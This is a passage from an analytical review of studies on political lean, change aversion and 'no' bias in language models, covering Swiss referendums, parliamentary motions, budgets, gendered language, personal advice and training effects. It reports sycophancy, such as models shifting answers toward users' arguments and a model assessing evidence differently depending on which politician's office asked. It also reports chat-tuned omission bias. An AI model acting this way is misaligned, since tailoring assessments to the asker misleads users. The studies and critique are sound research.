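GPT-5.4 matched the result in 47 of the 48 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 in 46. Each matched 12 of the 13 close results, which random guessing would achieve less than once in 500 attempts. Knowledge of Swiss opinion would help a model beat chance, but results this close are hard to predict, and memorisation is a more likely explanation. These two models also gave the most consistent answers across languages. Barmettler cites the inconsistency of Mistral and Llama as evidence against memorisation, but this evidence applies only to those two models.

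Memory of the results could explain both why some models matched the electorate and why models moved towards the centre. A model that repeated every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party had backed the winning side, so it would appear centrist if centre parties win more often than left-wing ones. Barmettler accepts the first explanation but rejects the second, mistakenly arguing that knowing the results does not determine which party a model agrees with.

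The GLP, one such party, backed the winning side on 33 of the 46 proposals on which it took a side, according to its list. A model with perfect recall of the results would therefore agree with the GLP 72 per cent of the time. The evidence for Die Mitte is indirect. It was the party most often in the majority in the parliament elected in 2019, according to Swissinfo's *high alignment between Greens and Social Democrats*, and voters usually side with parliament. Schaub (2023), in *Wer wird bei Volksabstimmungen gemolken?*, reports that parliament has lost only 19 per cent of national votes since 2000, although it lost 9 of 24 between autumn 2020 and February 2022.

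These figures suggest that Die Mitte is usually on the winning side, but not always. It opposed the law on taxing married couples separately, according to the database Swissvotes, but voters accepted it in March 2026.

The two models with nearly perfect scores almost always voted with the result, so their agreement with any party must be within a few points of that party's success rate. Claude, one of the two, agreed most with the GLP rather than with a left-wing party. The SP and the Greens therefore cannot have won much more often than the GLP, and may well have won less often.

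Barmettler tested directly whether the models were remembering results by comparing votes held before and after each model's release, since a model cannot have read about the later results. None of the differences was statistically significant. Command A matched 80.0 per cent of the 40 earlier results and 75.0 per cent of the 8 later ones, and Llama matched 75.0 and 62.5 per cent.

Eight votes are too few for this test. The drop in Command A's later score would have been significant only if the score had fallen to three out of eight or lower. A model with no memory of the results, guessing at random, would score that low only about a third of the time.

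The eight later results were also unusually easy to predict. Five of the proposals were popular initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures, and all of them failed. The other three came from parliament and passed. Initiatives usually fail, with only 26 of 234 succeeding between 1848 and 2024, according to the Federal Statistical Office. Predicting that every initiative would fail and everything else would pass would have given the right answer for all eight later results, but only 27 of the 40 earlier ones. The easier later results could hide a loss of accuracy after release. The test also provides no figures for GPT-5.4 or Claude, the models most likely to have relied on memory.

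DeepSeek is a good counterexample to the memory explanation. It followed Die Mitte's recommendation on 88.4 per cent of the votes but matched only 69.6 per cent of the results, including 5 of the 13 close ones, which a model repeating results would not do. DeepSeek also agreed with the Swiss government on 89.1 per cent of the votes. Barmettler interprets this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the two rates are too similar to tell which explanation is right. The prompts came from a booklet the government publishes, so DeepSeek may have picked up the government's attitude from the text.

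The same shift could therefore have different causes in different models. Memory is the most plausible cause for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and frequent rejection is the most plausible for Grok and Mistral. Researchers could rule out memory by using invented proposals, or real ones with the dates and key details changed.

### Motions in three parliaments

A much larger collection of votes suggests that chat models lean left or centre-left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) compared models' votes with those of political parties on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The comparison covered 15 Dutch, 9 Norwegian and 10 Spanish parties. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal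 numbers that training adjusts).

A motion usually opens with reasons and ends with a request for action. Chen and colleagues removed the reasons, because persuasive wording might have influenced the models, and told each model to vote "for" or "against". For Spain, they also allowed abstention. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones. Small models sometimes changed a vote when the researchers reworded the instruction, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

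Chen and colleagues also estimated the models' political positions. Political scientists regularly rate European parties on an economic axis from left to right and a cultural axis from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts these ratings from a party's votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left one party out and predicted its position from the others, the method accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

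The resulting positions are more moderate than the agreement figures suggest. On the Dutch map, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, which runs from 0 to 10, and about 5 to 6 on the cultural axis, where the progressive parties score 1 to 2. In Norway, the models were closer to the left-wing parties, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre.

Chen and colleagues do not report how often each model voted "for", and their main analysis does not adjust for this rate. If left-wing parties supported more of the motions than right-wing parties did, a model that always voted "for" would look left-wing. Ceron and colleagues analysed agreement and disagreement separately because of this problem.

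At least some of the models seem to have favoured one answer. In an appendix on rewording, Chen and colleagues mention models "with a strong tendency toward a specific stance". They reversed the order of the two options and replaced the words "for" and "against", and found that the overall pattern did not change. A preference for a particular word, or for the option listed first or second, is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. A general tendency to accept or reject proposals still could, because neither change would affect it.

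On the Spanish map, the models lie along an almost straight diagonal line, which is another reason to check. Because the regression is linear, models that differed mainly in how often they voted "for" would form such a line, but real political differences could also produce one.

A second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. Chen and colleagues told the models that a particular party had submitted the motion, and measured how much support rose or fell compared with the same motion without a party's name. A constant tendency to vote "for" or "against" largely cancels out in this comparison. Most models became less supportive when the named party was right-wing, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. There were exceptions, such as Mistral 7B, which became less supportive when nearly any Norwegian party was named. The experiment is good evidence of bias against right-wing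 parties, but it does not measure a model's support for right-wing policies when no sponsor is named.

Barmettler predicts that models will move to the right on any task that poses concrete trade-offs, in any country. The parliamentary study makes it harder to claim that a left lean disappears as soon as a model is given a real proposal. It does not clearly refute Barmettler's prediction, though, because the shortened motions left out most of the discussion of trade-offs and the study did not also give the models a questionnaire.

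Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Barmettler tested the leading models of early 2026, while Chen and colleagues tested older or much smaller ones. Referendum results are also far better known than the fate of a routine parliamentary motion, so models are less able to rely on memory in the parliamentary votes. Finally, accepting a referendum proposal usually changes the law or the constitution, while a motion may only ask the government to look into something or to keep a policy it was planning to drop, so a vote "for" is not always a vote for change. A cautious model could therefore support many such left-wing motions and still reject left-wing referendum proposals.

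### Dividing a social budget

Dividing a budget is another concrete task, and it doesn't involve the word "no". In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 per cent, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in reality, and gave housing more than four times its real share.

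Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that this pattern does not fit a left-right scale, because one might expect a left-leaning model to favour pensions. They suggest that the models give more to subjects that dominate public debate, such as the housing shortage.

The layout of the task may have contributed. The 12 areas contained 72 smaller categories, including 5 for pensions and 7 for housing. Splitting the budget equally among the categories would give pensions 7 per cent and housing 10 per cent. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8 per cent in both countries, close to an equal split, but Claude gave them 26 per cent in Spain and 20 per cent in Germany. The models also had to fund education and justice, which had no separate shares in the real budgets used for comparison, so some shortfall in pensions was unavoidable.

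The large gap between the models' budgets and the real ones is weak evidence against change aversion, because the prompts stated only the total budget and the country's main problems, not how the government currently divides the money. A model could have deliberately kept existing spending only if it already knew the figures. A fairer test would give the models the current shares and ask what they would change.

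## What models say when asked about changing a norm

People may ask a chat model whether to accept an arranged marriage, how to refer to a colleague in an email, or what to tell a minister about a new regulation, but they rarely ask it to vote on a motion or divide a national budget. The norm in the more common questions is often a custom or a way of speaking that no parliament passed and that changes only when enough people stop following it.

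No published study seems to have asked chat models whether a custom should change and then repeated the question with the opposite custom in place. The closest studies cover word choice, personal advice and policy briefings. In most of their cases, the existing norm is traditional and departing from it is the progressive or individualist choice. These cases resemble country A in the voting age example, and a mixed result is hard to interpret without a country B for comparison.

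### Gendered language

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines two progressive reforms of gendered English usage: replacing role nouns such as "congressman" with "congressperson", and using "they" for a single person.

To measure word choice, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Casey is a …", and calculated how likely it was to continue with "congressperson", "congresswoman" or "congressman". The reform share is the probability of the neutral word divided by the sum of all three. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the reform share is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 per cent. They did this with 40 names, 52 sets of role nouns (12 for the OpenAI models) and 40 sentences with pronouns.

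ChatGPT does not provide these probabilities, so Watson and colleagues used nine other models: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, three Google Flan-T5 models and three Meta Llama models. Four were base models, and only OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had been trained with human feedback. The results are dated and may not describe current chat models.

In the first experiment, the researchers told the model what kind of language to use, then asked it for the best word to complete a sentence. Some instructions named a quality, such as "correct" or "natural". Others named a political leaning (progressive, liberal or conservative) or described an attitude, such as wanting inclusive language or respecting traditional values. The researchers then checked whether the reform share for "correct" and "natural" language was closer to the progressive or the conservative share.

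For pronouns, "correct" and "natural" language was closer to the language models used when told to sound conservative. This excludes two Flan-T5 models that did not respond to the political instructions as expected. For role nouns, the result varied between models. When the researchers compared "correct" and "natural" language with the attitudes instead of the political labels, it was closer to the conservative side in almost every case, for both reforms.

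The choice of comparison partly explains that last result. Suppose a model's reform share is 20 per cent for "correct" language, 10 per cent for both conservative instructions, 25 per cent for the label "progressive" and 70 per cent for the attitude "inclusive". Its "correct" language is then closer to the progressive label than to the conservative one, but closer to the conservative attitude than to the progressive one. Watson and colleagues did find higher reform shares for the progressive attitudes than for the labels. Asking for inclusive language is close to asking for the reform itself, so "correct" language will usually have a lower reform share.

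Only the pronouns showed a clear conservative pattern with the political labels, and Watson and colleagues suggest that this is because neutral role nouns are better established than singular "they". A tendency towards common usage fits this difference better than a conservative view of gender, which should have affected both the nouns and the pronouns. That tendency resembles change aversion, but ordinary training could produce it, since words that occur often in the training text tend to get high probabilities.

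The second experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to the choice of words. Some prompts contained only a plain sentence, such as "Hayden left their computer on", while others asked which word was best or began with a remark about the choice. Watson and colleagues report regression coefficients for these conditions. If they used the usual logit link, the reform share for a typical sentence is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the coefficient for a plain sentence plus the coefficient for any remark. For text-davinci-003 and singular "they", x is −2.98 for a plain sentence, which gives a share of 5 per cent. A remark that the model is choosing a pronoun raises x to −2.98 + 2.23 = −0.75 and the share to 32 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other remarks.

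| Remark before the sentence | Singular "they" (%) | Neutral role nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 |
| The model is choosing between words | 32 | 70 |
| The language should be gender-inclusive | 75 | 80 |
| Hayden uses "they" (or gender-neutral language) | 90 | 69 |

Mentioning the choice of words, without favouring the reformed ones, made text-davinci-003 much more likely to use them. Most of the other GPT and Llama models moved in the same direction, but often by less. Llama 3.1's share for "they", for example, rose only from 4 to 8 per cent. The Flan-T5 models showed no consistent pattern, and asking which word best "refers" to the person generally made "they" less likely.

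The models that followed this pattern were therefore more open to reform when a prompt raised the question of usage than when they were just writing a sentence. If current chat models have the same gap, a model could recommend "chairperson" to a user who asks, but write "chairman" when it drafts the minutes. The drafts may affect the norm more than the advice does, since most people who ask for minutes do not ask about the wording.

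Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on current chat models. The best later evidence is a set of examples in *ProText* (2026), where GPT and Gemini models rewrote texts that did not state a person's gender. Given a message from someone about to marry a woman called Joselyn, a GPT model wrote of a "local resident" announcing "their engagement". These examples show that newer models sometimes follow the reform without being asked, but they don't show how often this happens.

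### Advice about family, work and religion

When giving personal advice, chat models seem quite willing to suggest departing from custom. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most set the user's wishes against the expectations of family, work or community, and all end with "What should I do?" In every dilemma, the existing norm is the traditional one. The prompts were written as if from users in ten countries, in English or the local language, and only some named the country.

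Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). To see whether the advice was more individualist than local opinion, Jeripity Venkata subtracted from each score a value for the country, based on a related question in the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist by an average of 0.76 points. The last column of the table adds the survey values back to give the average score of the advice itself for five of the dilemmas.

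| Dilemma | What custom expects | Gap from survey value | Average advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career after marriage | The wife gives up her job | +1.85 | 4.3 |
| Arranged marriage | The user accepts the match | +1.78 | 4.2 |
| Unhappy marriage | The couple stay together | +1.44 | 3.9 |
| Religious event or career | The user attends the event | −0.04 | 3.2 |
| A manager's mistake | The user does not object openly | −0.26 | 3.1 |

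The advice on marriage and women's work is evidence against a strong aversion to change. It fits a left lean, but also a general preference for individual choice. Jeripity Venkata describes the advice about the manager as deferential, yet its average score is close to the middle of the scale. It looks deferential only in comparison with the survey values, which are doubtful. Nigeria's value for divorce is exactly 1 and Japan's is exactly 5. Under the stated method, every Nigerian respondent would have to have given one extreme answer and every Japanese respondent the other. More likely, the calculation rescaled the values so that the most extreme countries fell at 1 and 5. The survey values don't affect the last column, because adding them back cancels them out.

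In most of the dilemmas, the user also reveals what they want. The wife writes, "I do not want to give up my career", so a model that supported her wishes would advise her to keep it. A useful comparison would be a wife who wants to stop working but whose community expects both partners to earn. A left-leaning model might encourage her to keep her job, while one that supports her wishes would help her leave it.

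In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) varied the wishes of the people involved in scenarios where a person encounters a local custom, such as tipping 15 to 20 per cent in an American restaurant or covering one's hair in Afghanistan. The model chooses between following the custom and allowing a personal preference. Many of these customs have no clear political side, though the rule about covering hair is traditional. Neither choice is a "no", and following a custom often requires action, so neither a bias towards "no" nor a preference for inaction would make a model follow every custom.

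Mistral 7B nearly always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini made more exceptions, especially when the local person preferred one. Models generally accepted identity, health or direct communication as reasons for an exception more readily than habit or convenience. This suggests that most of them took the reason into account instead of following the custom automatically.

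Borah and colleagues also gave 63 scenarios to 200 people in five countries. GPT-5.4 mini, Llama and a small Qwen model chose the custom more often than the people did, while Mistral chose it about as often. Since Mistral had been the most rigid model in the main test, the form of the question probably has a large effect. All these answers concern one person's behaviour, so a model could advise a guest to follow a custom and still advise the hosts to abandon it if they asked.

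A model may also depart from a norm because it does not know that the norm applies. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and one secular one. The norms are mostly religious obligations, many of them traditional. The prompt either left out the user's faith, stated it in one sentence, or included a one-page guide to the tradition. Two judging models scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would say).

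When the models weren't told the user's faith, they gave secular advice that presented binding rules as options. The average score was below zero for the two traditions with the most demanding rules. Adding one sentence about the user's faith raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point. The scores are less reliable because one of the judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, also judged its own answers, and competent reviewers had audited only three of the eight sets of dilemmas. But this increase makes it unlikely that a fixed progressive view explains all of the secular advice.

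### The user's views as a rival explanation

A chat model might have no stable tendency towards norms and simply go along with the user, as in one conversation that Kadous and colleagues describe. A practising Catholic has to decide on behalf of a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. The existing religious norm forbids assisted dying, which is the conservative position. GPT-5.6 Terra first upheld the Church's teaching and recommended palliative care. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it replied that, under certain conditions, the father's own choice would carry "very great weight", and its score fell from +1 to −1. The model was arguably just following an instruction, but it gave opposing advice about the same norm within one conversation.

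A user's politics can affect a model's answers even without such a request. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They supplied the opinions through ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, which both carry information about a user between conversations. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated opinions.

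When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested measures such as border security, local school choice and term limits for Congress to the account with Republican opinions in its instructions. To the account with Democratic opinions, it suggested school funding, automatic voter registration and clean energy. The user's apparent politics affected which changes ChatGPT proposed. But all the suggestions involve change because the question asked for improvements, so the answers don't show whether ChatGPT would otherwise have preferred to leave things alone.

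Another of the eight questions comes closer to testing an existing rule. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked whether voter registration should be necessary in America, where it generally is. Abolishing the requirement would be the progressive option. All five answers supported keeping it, whatever the user's politics, including the answer for the account without opinions. A "no" bias cannot explain this result, because keeping the rule meant answering "yes". But this is one question with one answer per condition, and there are good reasons to keep registration, since officials need some list of eligible voters. The answers also mentioned easier methods, such as automatic registration.

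Arguments can shift a model's answers further. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models the 62 Political Compass statements, alone and with an argument for or against each one. The table shows the average answers when the argument was in the same prompt as the statement, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument |
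|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Kaur interprets the shifts as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Most of the averages moved towards the argument, but supporting arguments hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, and opposing arguments made Llama 3.2 agree slightly more. An argument can also be a sensible reason to change an answer. Testing for sycophancy would require a user who states an opinion without giving reasons.

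The statements rarely specify an existing norm, so it is unclear whether these shifts move toward or away from one. But some of the answers that changed most were about disputed institutions, for example whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation and whether charity is better than social security. Answers changed much less on whether anyone can "feel naturally homosexual" and whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. The user's views may therefore affect answers most on the issues where people are likely to seek advice about reform.

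AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a similar effect in policy advice. A model had to reply to two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken of Germany's centre-left SPD and one from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution about sweeping regulation, each with "medium" confidence.

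AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite opinions on regulation, and either difference could explain it. The emails did not describe the current law, so neither answer can be classified as defending or changing it. AlgorithmWatch also notes that similar changes did not have this effect in other tests. Even so, an official who asked only once would not have known that the assessment of the evidence could depend on who was asking.

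Users' opinions do not fully determine which party a model recommends, however. An article from the University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, describes a test in which chat models recommended Danish parties to invented voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives or two other parties first. A model that only matched voters' opinions to parties should have put the Conservatives first for some voters, and a left lean does not explain the extra recommendations for Liberal Alliance.

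### Whether a neutral answer protects the existing norm

A model can also avoid recommending anything. The tests OpenAI and Anthropic publish reward even-handed answers on contested political questions, and OpenAI's test also penalises needless refusals. The effect of an even-handed answer on an existing norm depends on the kind of norm.

There is a good argument that balanced answers about laws favor the existing law. Reformers have to win a majority, while defenders only need enough people to remain undecided. If balanced answers leave undecided users undecided, they make change less likely, whichever side passed the law. For example, they would protect a high minimum wage from a cut as much as a low one from an increase. The model would then seem averse to change even if it had no such tendency.

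A balanced answer can still change a user's mind, because someone who has heard only the case for a law will learn the case against it. The effect depends on which arguments the user already knew. Balance could therefore help whichever side is heard less in public debate, whether that is reformers or defenders of the existing rule.

Balanced answers can weaken customs more easily because many customs depend on people treating them as settled. If a family expects a daughter to accept an arranged marriage, an answer that lists refusal as one reasonable option already departs from the custom. The secular advice in *FaithfulBench* has the same effect when it presents a religious duty as a choice. Balance can also favour an older norm. In a place where nearly everyone accepts that married women work, an answer that gives equal space to the view that they shouldn't makes that view look more widely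 accepted than it is.

A model often cannot stay neutral about language. When it drafts a letter, it has to write "he", "she" or "they", or rephrase the sentence to avoid a pronoun. It still has to make this choice if it declines to take a position on the reform, and avoiding gendered words amounts to following part of the reform.

Balanced answers therefore probably favour the existing rule in many legal disputes, but there is no reason to expect the same for customs. To measure this effect, researchers would need to ask people their opinion of a norm before and after they read a balanced answer, and to test both progressive and conservative norms.

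### A test using the voting age

The four voting age questions could form the basis of a better test of advice. A user from an invented country describes the law and asks what the country should do, and the model answers in its own words. People then record whether the answer favours 16, favours 18 or recommends neither. A second model could do most of this work if people check a sample. The test would vary four things:

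- The rule in force is 18 in country A and 16 in country B, as before.
- The user asks whether to change the rule, whether to keep it, or simply which age is best.
- If parliament does nothing, the rule either stays in force or lapses and gives way to the other age.
- The user expresses no opinion, supports 16 or supports 18.

Each tendency would produce a different pattern.

| Pattern in the advice | What it supports |
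|---|---|
| Favours 16 in both countries | Left lean |
| Favours the rule in force, even when it is about to lapse | Change aversion |
| Favours whichever age will apply if parliament does nothing | Preference for inaction |
| Rejects both changing the rule and keeping it | "No" bias |
| Favours whichever age the user supports | Following the user |
| Sets out both sides without a recommendation | Neutrality |

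Real answers will mix these patterns, so the test needs scores. Take the cases where the user expresses no opinion and the rule stays in force unless parliament acts, with equal numbers of questions about changing and keeping it. Let A₁₆ be the share of answers about country A that favour 16, and define A₁₈, B₁₆ and B₁₈ in the same way. Then:

- left lean = (A₁₆ − A₁₈ + B₁₆ − B₁₈) / 2
- change aversion = (A₁₈ − A₁₆ + B₁₆ − B₁₈) / 2
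- neutrality = 1 − (A₁₆ + A₁₈ + B₁₆ + B₁₈) / 2

Suppose 45 per cent of a model's answers about country A favour 16 and 15 per cent favour 18, while 60 per cent of its answers about country B favour 16 and 5 per cent favour 18. Its left lean is 0.425, its change aversion is 0.125, and 37.5 per cent of its answers are neutral. With 200 independent answers per country, the standard error of left lean and of change aversion is at most 0.05, so this change aversion would be distinguishable from zero.

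The change aversion score could still include a preference for inaction, which the cases with a lapsing law would reveal. If the model favours 16 more often in country A when the limit of 18 is about to lapse, it is responding to the default. The difference between its answers to users who support 16 and users who support 18 measures how far it follows the user.

If the test covered only the voting age, a model drawn to common rules might recommend 18 in both invented countries, because most real countries use that age, and so appear right-wing. The results for singular "they" suggest that this is a real possibility. The test should therefore include many issues, some where the progressive rule is more common worldwide and some where the conservative rule is more common.

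The same design works for customs and language. One version could describe a wife who wants to keep her job in a community that expects wives to give up paid work, and another a wife who wants to leave her job in a community that expects wives to keep working. For language, a club's rules could use "chairman" in one version and "chairperson" in the other. The researchers would ask the model whether the club should change the word and, in a separate conversation, ask it to draft a notice for the next meeting, to see whether its usage matches its advice.

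## What training and model size do to each tendency

Chat models' progressive lean and preference for inaction could have the same cause. Developers train the models to avoid harm, and people who rate answers for harmlessness may favour both progressive opinions and advice to hold back. If this explains both tendencies, training that weakens one will probably weaken the other. A developer could change just one of them if they have separate causes.

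### Comparing a base model with its chat version

The most direct way to look for a cause is to ask a base model and the chat model built from it the same questions. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so a tendency that appears only in the chat model points to fine-tuning. A third model with the same base but different fine-tuning can show whether any fine-tuning has this effect or only fine-tuning for conversation.

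In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which researchers made by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and "no" biases, while the base version and Centaur did not. Further training alone therefore does not produce these biases, and something specific to chat training probably does.

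People's ratings are one possible cause of the models' bias toward "no". Raters may have scored cautious replies higher. They probably did not pass on a "no" bias of their own, since the people in these studies showed none. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of lay people and developers can be a bad guide to moral AI.

Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning. Their caution is justified because they compared versions of one model family, and other companies fine-tune differently. The effect may also depend on the dilemmas. In OMIT, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 showed only a slight omission bias. The fourth study may have used the same size, which would make its comparison with Centaur fair. If so, the same model showed a strong bias on one set of dilemmas and a slight one on another.

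A base model may also appear unbiased because its answers have little to do with the question. Suppose a share r of a model's answers is random, with "yes" and "no" (or "agree" and "disagree") equally likely. The random answers cancel out on average, so both scores shrink by the same factor:

- measured left lean = (1 − r) × left lean in the other answers
- measured omission rate minus action rate = (1 − r) × the same difference in the other answers

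If both tendencies measure 0.4 in the answers that are not random, a base model that answers at random 75% of the time (r = 0.75) would score 0.1 on each, and a chat version with r = 0.25 would score 0.3. Fine-tuning would seem to have tripled both tendencies, although it had only taught the model to answer the question.

Researchers can check whether a model is answering paired dilemmas at random by reporting how often it favours the same outcome in both versions. Random answers would do so half the time. If a base model showed no omission bias but favoured the same outcome in well over 50 per cent of pairs, that would be much better evidence that fine-tuning introduces the bias. Centaur already provides some evidence, because its training consisted of answering questions, so random answers are a less plausible reason for its lack of bias.

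### Fine-tuning or the training text

Faulborn and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for political answers, using four pairs of models based on Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama. The fine-tuned versions were generally further left, although the scores were often unstable.

Their method may have treated the two kinds of model differently. Most prompts allowed free answers, which a separate model classified as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers left out unrelated answers and dropped about a third of the data because the classification was too uncertain. These exclusions probably removed more answers from base models, which are more likely to go off topic. The base models' remaining answers could also have been more random, which would have pulled their scores towards zero.

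Random answers cannot explain the older result from Santurkar and colleagues as easily, because randomness can shrink a lean but not reverse it. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, the base models in that study leaned conservative, and models fine-tuned with human feedback moved left.

The rival view is that models learn their politics from the training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) tested this with models including OLMo 3, whose complete pre- and post-training data are available. All the datasets contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. Across a range of policy issues, the average correlation between the stances in the data and the models' own stances was 0.88.

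The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way politically as the fine-tuned versions. Its stances correlated at 0.91 with those in text from its pretraining data. After training on example answers, its stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the examples. The study concludes that the model's answers already match its training data before fine-tuning.

A correlation shows whether a model leans furthest on the same issues as the text, but not how far it leans. Suppose a base model's lean on three issues is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the chat version's is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both versions have the same correlation with the text, even though the lean has tripled. So the OLMo 3 result is compatible with Faulborn and colleagues' result. The text may determine which way a model leans, and fine-tuning may make the lean stronger or more consistent.

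OLMo 3 is harder to reconcile with the conservative base models that Santurkar and colleagues found. Those models were older, and their developers may have trained them on a different mix of text. OLMo 3 is also the only family that the study could follow through all of training, so nobody knows how typical it is.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Llama models from Meta in the United States and Aya models from Cohere in Canada. The larger models in all three families gave mostly left-libertarian answers in most languages, and German was not one of the four exceptions. A Chinese company and an American one are unlikely to give raters the same political instructions, so the agreement suggests that the models learned from similar text. But companies can also fine-tune on similar example answers, including answers written by other companies' chat models,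 so comparing finished chat models cannot show at which stage of training the agreement arose.

There is a similar dispute about the origin of cognitive biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) scores models on various cognitive biases and looks at which models have similar scores. If models with the same base score similarly even when their fine-tuning data differ, the base is probably responsible. The study concludes that pretraining is the main cause and that chance differences between training runs add a little variation.

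This appears to contradict Cheung and colleagues, but a result about cognitive biases as a group may not hold for each bias. A bias might also be latent in a base model and appear only after fine-tuning. However, Centaur was fine-tuned from the same Llama 3.1 base as the chat version and did not show the biases, so if they were latent in that base, it took chat training or something like it to bring them out.

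### Whether a harmless and honest model must lean left

A left lean might also follow from what developers are trying to achieve. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that it does. ("Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.) The argument has five steps:

1. Developers fine-tune chat models to be harmless, helpful and honest.
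2. To make a model harmless, they train it to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These aims belong to progressive ethics, while alignment guidelines leave out values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
3. An honest model follows the best available evidence. This conflicts with denial of climate change or of the efficacy of vaccines, which is more common on the far right.
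4. Left-wing politics tends to do less harm. Hagendorff cites research that associates left-wing governments with lower military spending and less inequality, and American liberal governments with longer life expectancy.
5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

Correlations between governments and outcomes could at most make a left lean likely, so they do not support the conclusion that it is necessary. Some of the evidence comes only from the United States, and a government's average record does not show whether a particular left-wing proposal would do more good than harm.

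The second step assumes an agreed definition of harm, but political opponents often disagree about what counts as harm. In the abortion debate, for example, opponents see abortion itself as a grave harm, while supporters of legal abortion see a ban as one. An instruction to avoid harm settles the issue only once a developer or rater decides which harms count. Hagendorff acknowledges that harm avoidance is value-laden and that current guidelines leave out conservative priorities. But this means the lean results from choices that developers could have made differently.

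Hagendorff cites research by Fulay and colleagues (2024) in which pushing models to be more truthful on factual questions increased their left lean. But expert opinion can also contradict the left, for instance on the safety of approved genetically modified foods. Facts also leave many political choices open. A model can accept climate science without supporting a carbon tax, and no fact about 16-year-olds determines by itself what the voting age should be.

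Helpfulness is one of the three aims, but it plays no part in the final step. If a conservative asks for help with a speech, the most helpful response is a persuasive conservative speech. Developers who test for even-handedness are trying to make models give both sides this kind of help, and a model could do so while remaining harmless and honest.

Models' political leanings vary more than one would expect if a left lean were inevitable in well-aligned models. GPT-4 was close to the centre in the tests by Faulborn and colleagues, and a model's position can change with the language of the question. Hagendorff could reply that some models are less well aligned, or that even a slight left lean is consistent with the claim. Testing the first reply would require a measure of alignment that doesn't count progressive answers as a success. The second leaves most of the differences between models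 unexplained.

According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Rozado showed that fine-tuning on a limited amount of selected data can steer a model's politics, so ordinary chat training doesn't fix a model's position permanently. This result is weaker evidence against Hagendorff's argument, because a model moved to the right may also have become less harmless or less honest.

Despite these objections, chat models will probably lean left on issues where discrimination, exclusion and misinformation are the dominant concerns, as long as companies define harm mainly in those terms. This does less to explain why many models also lean left on economic questions such as rent controls.

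### Whether training for harmlessness could cause both

Avoiding harm can mean choosing the outcome with the least harm, or it can mean not causing harm oneself. Hagendorff relies on the first meaning when he cites the benefits of public health programmes, which exist only because governments act. When developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, they teach it something closer to the second, because the model avoids harm by declining to act.

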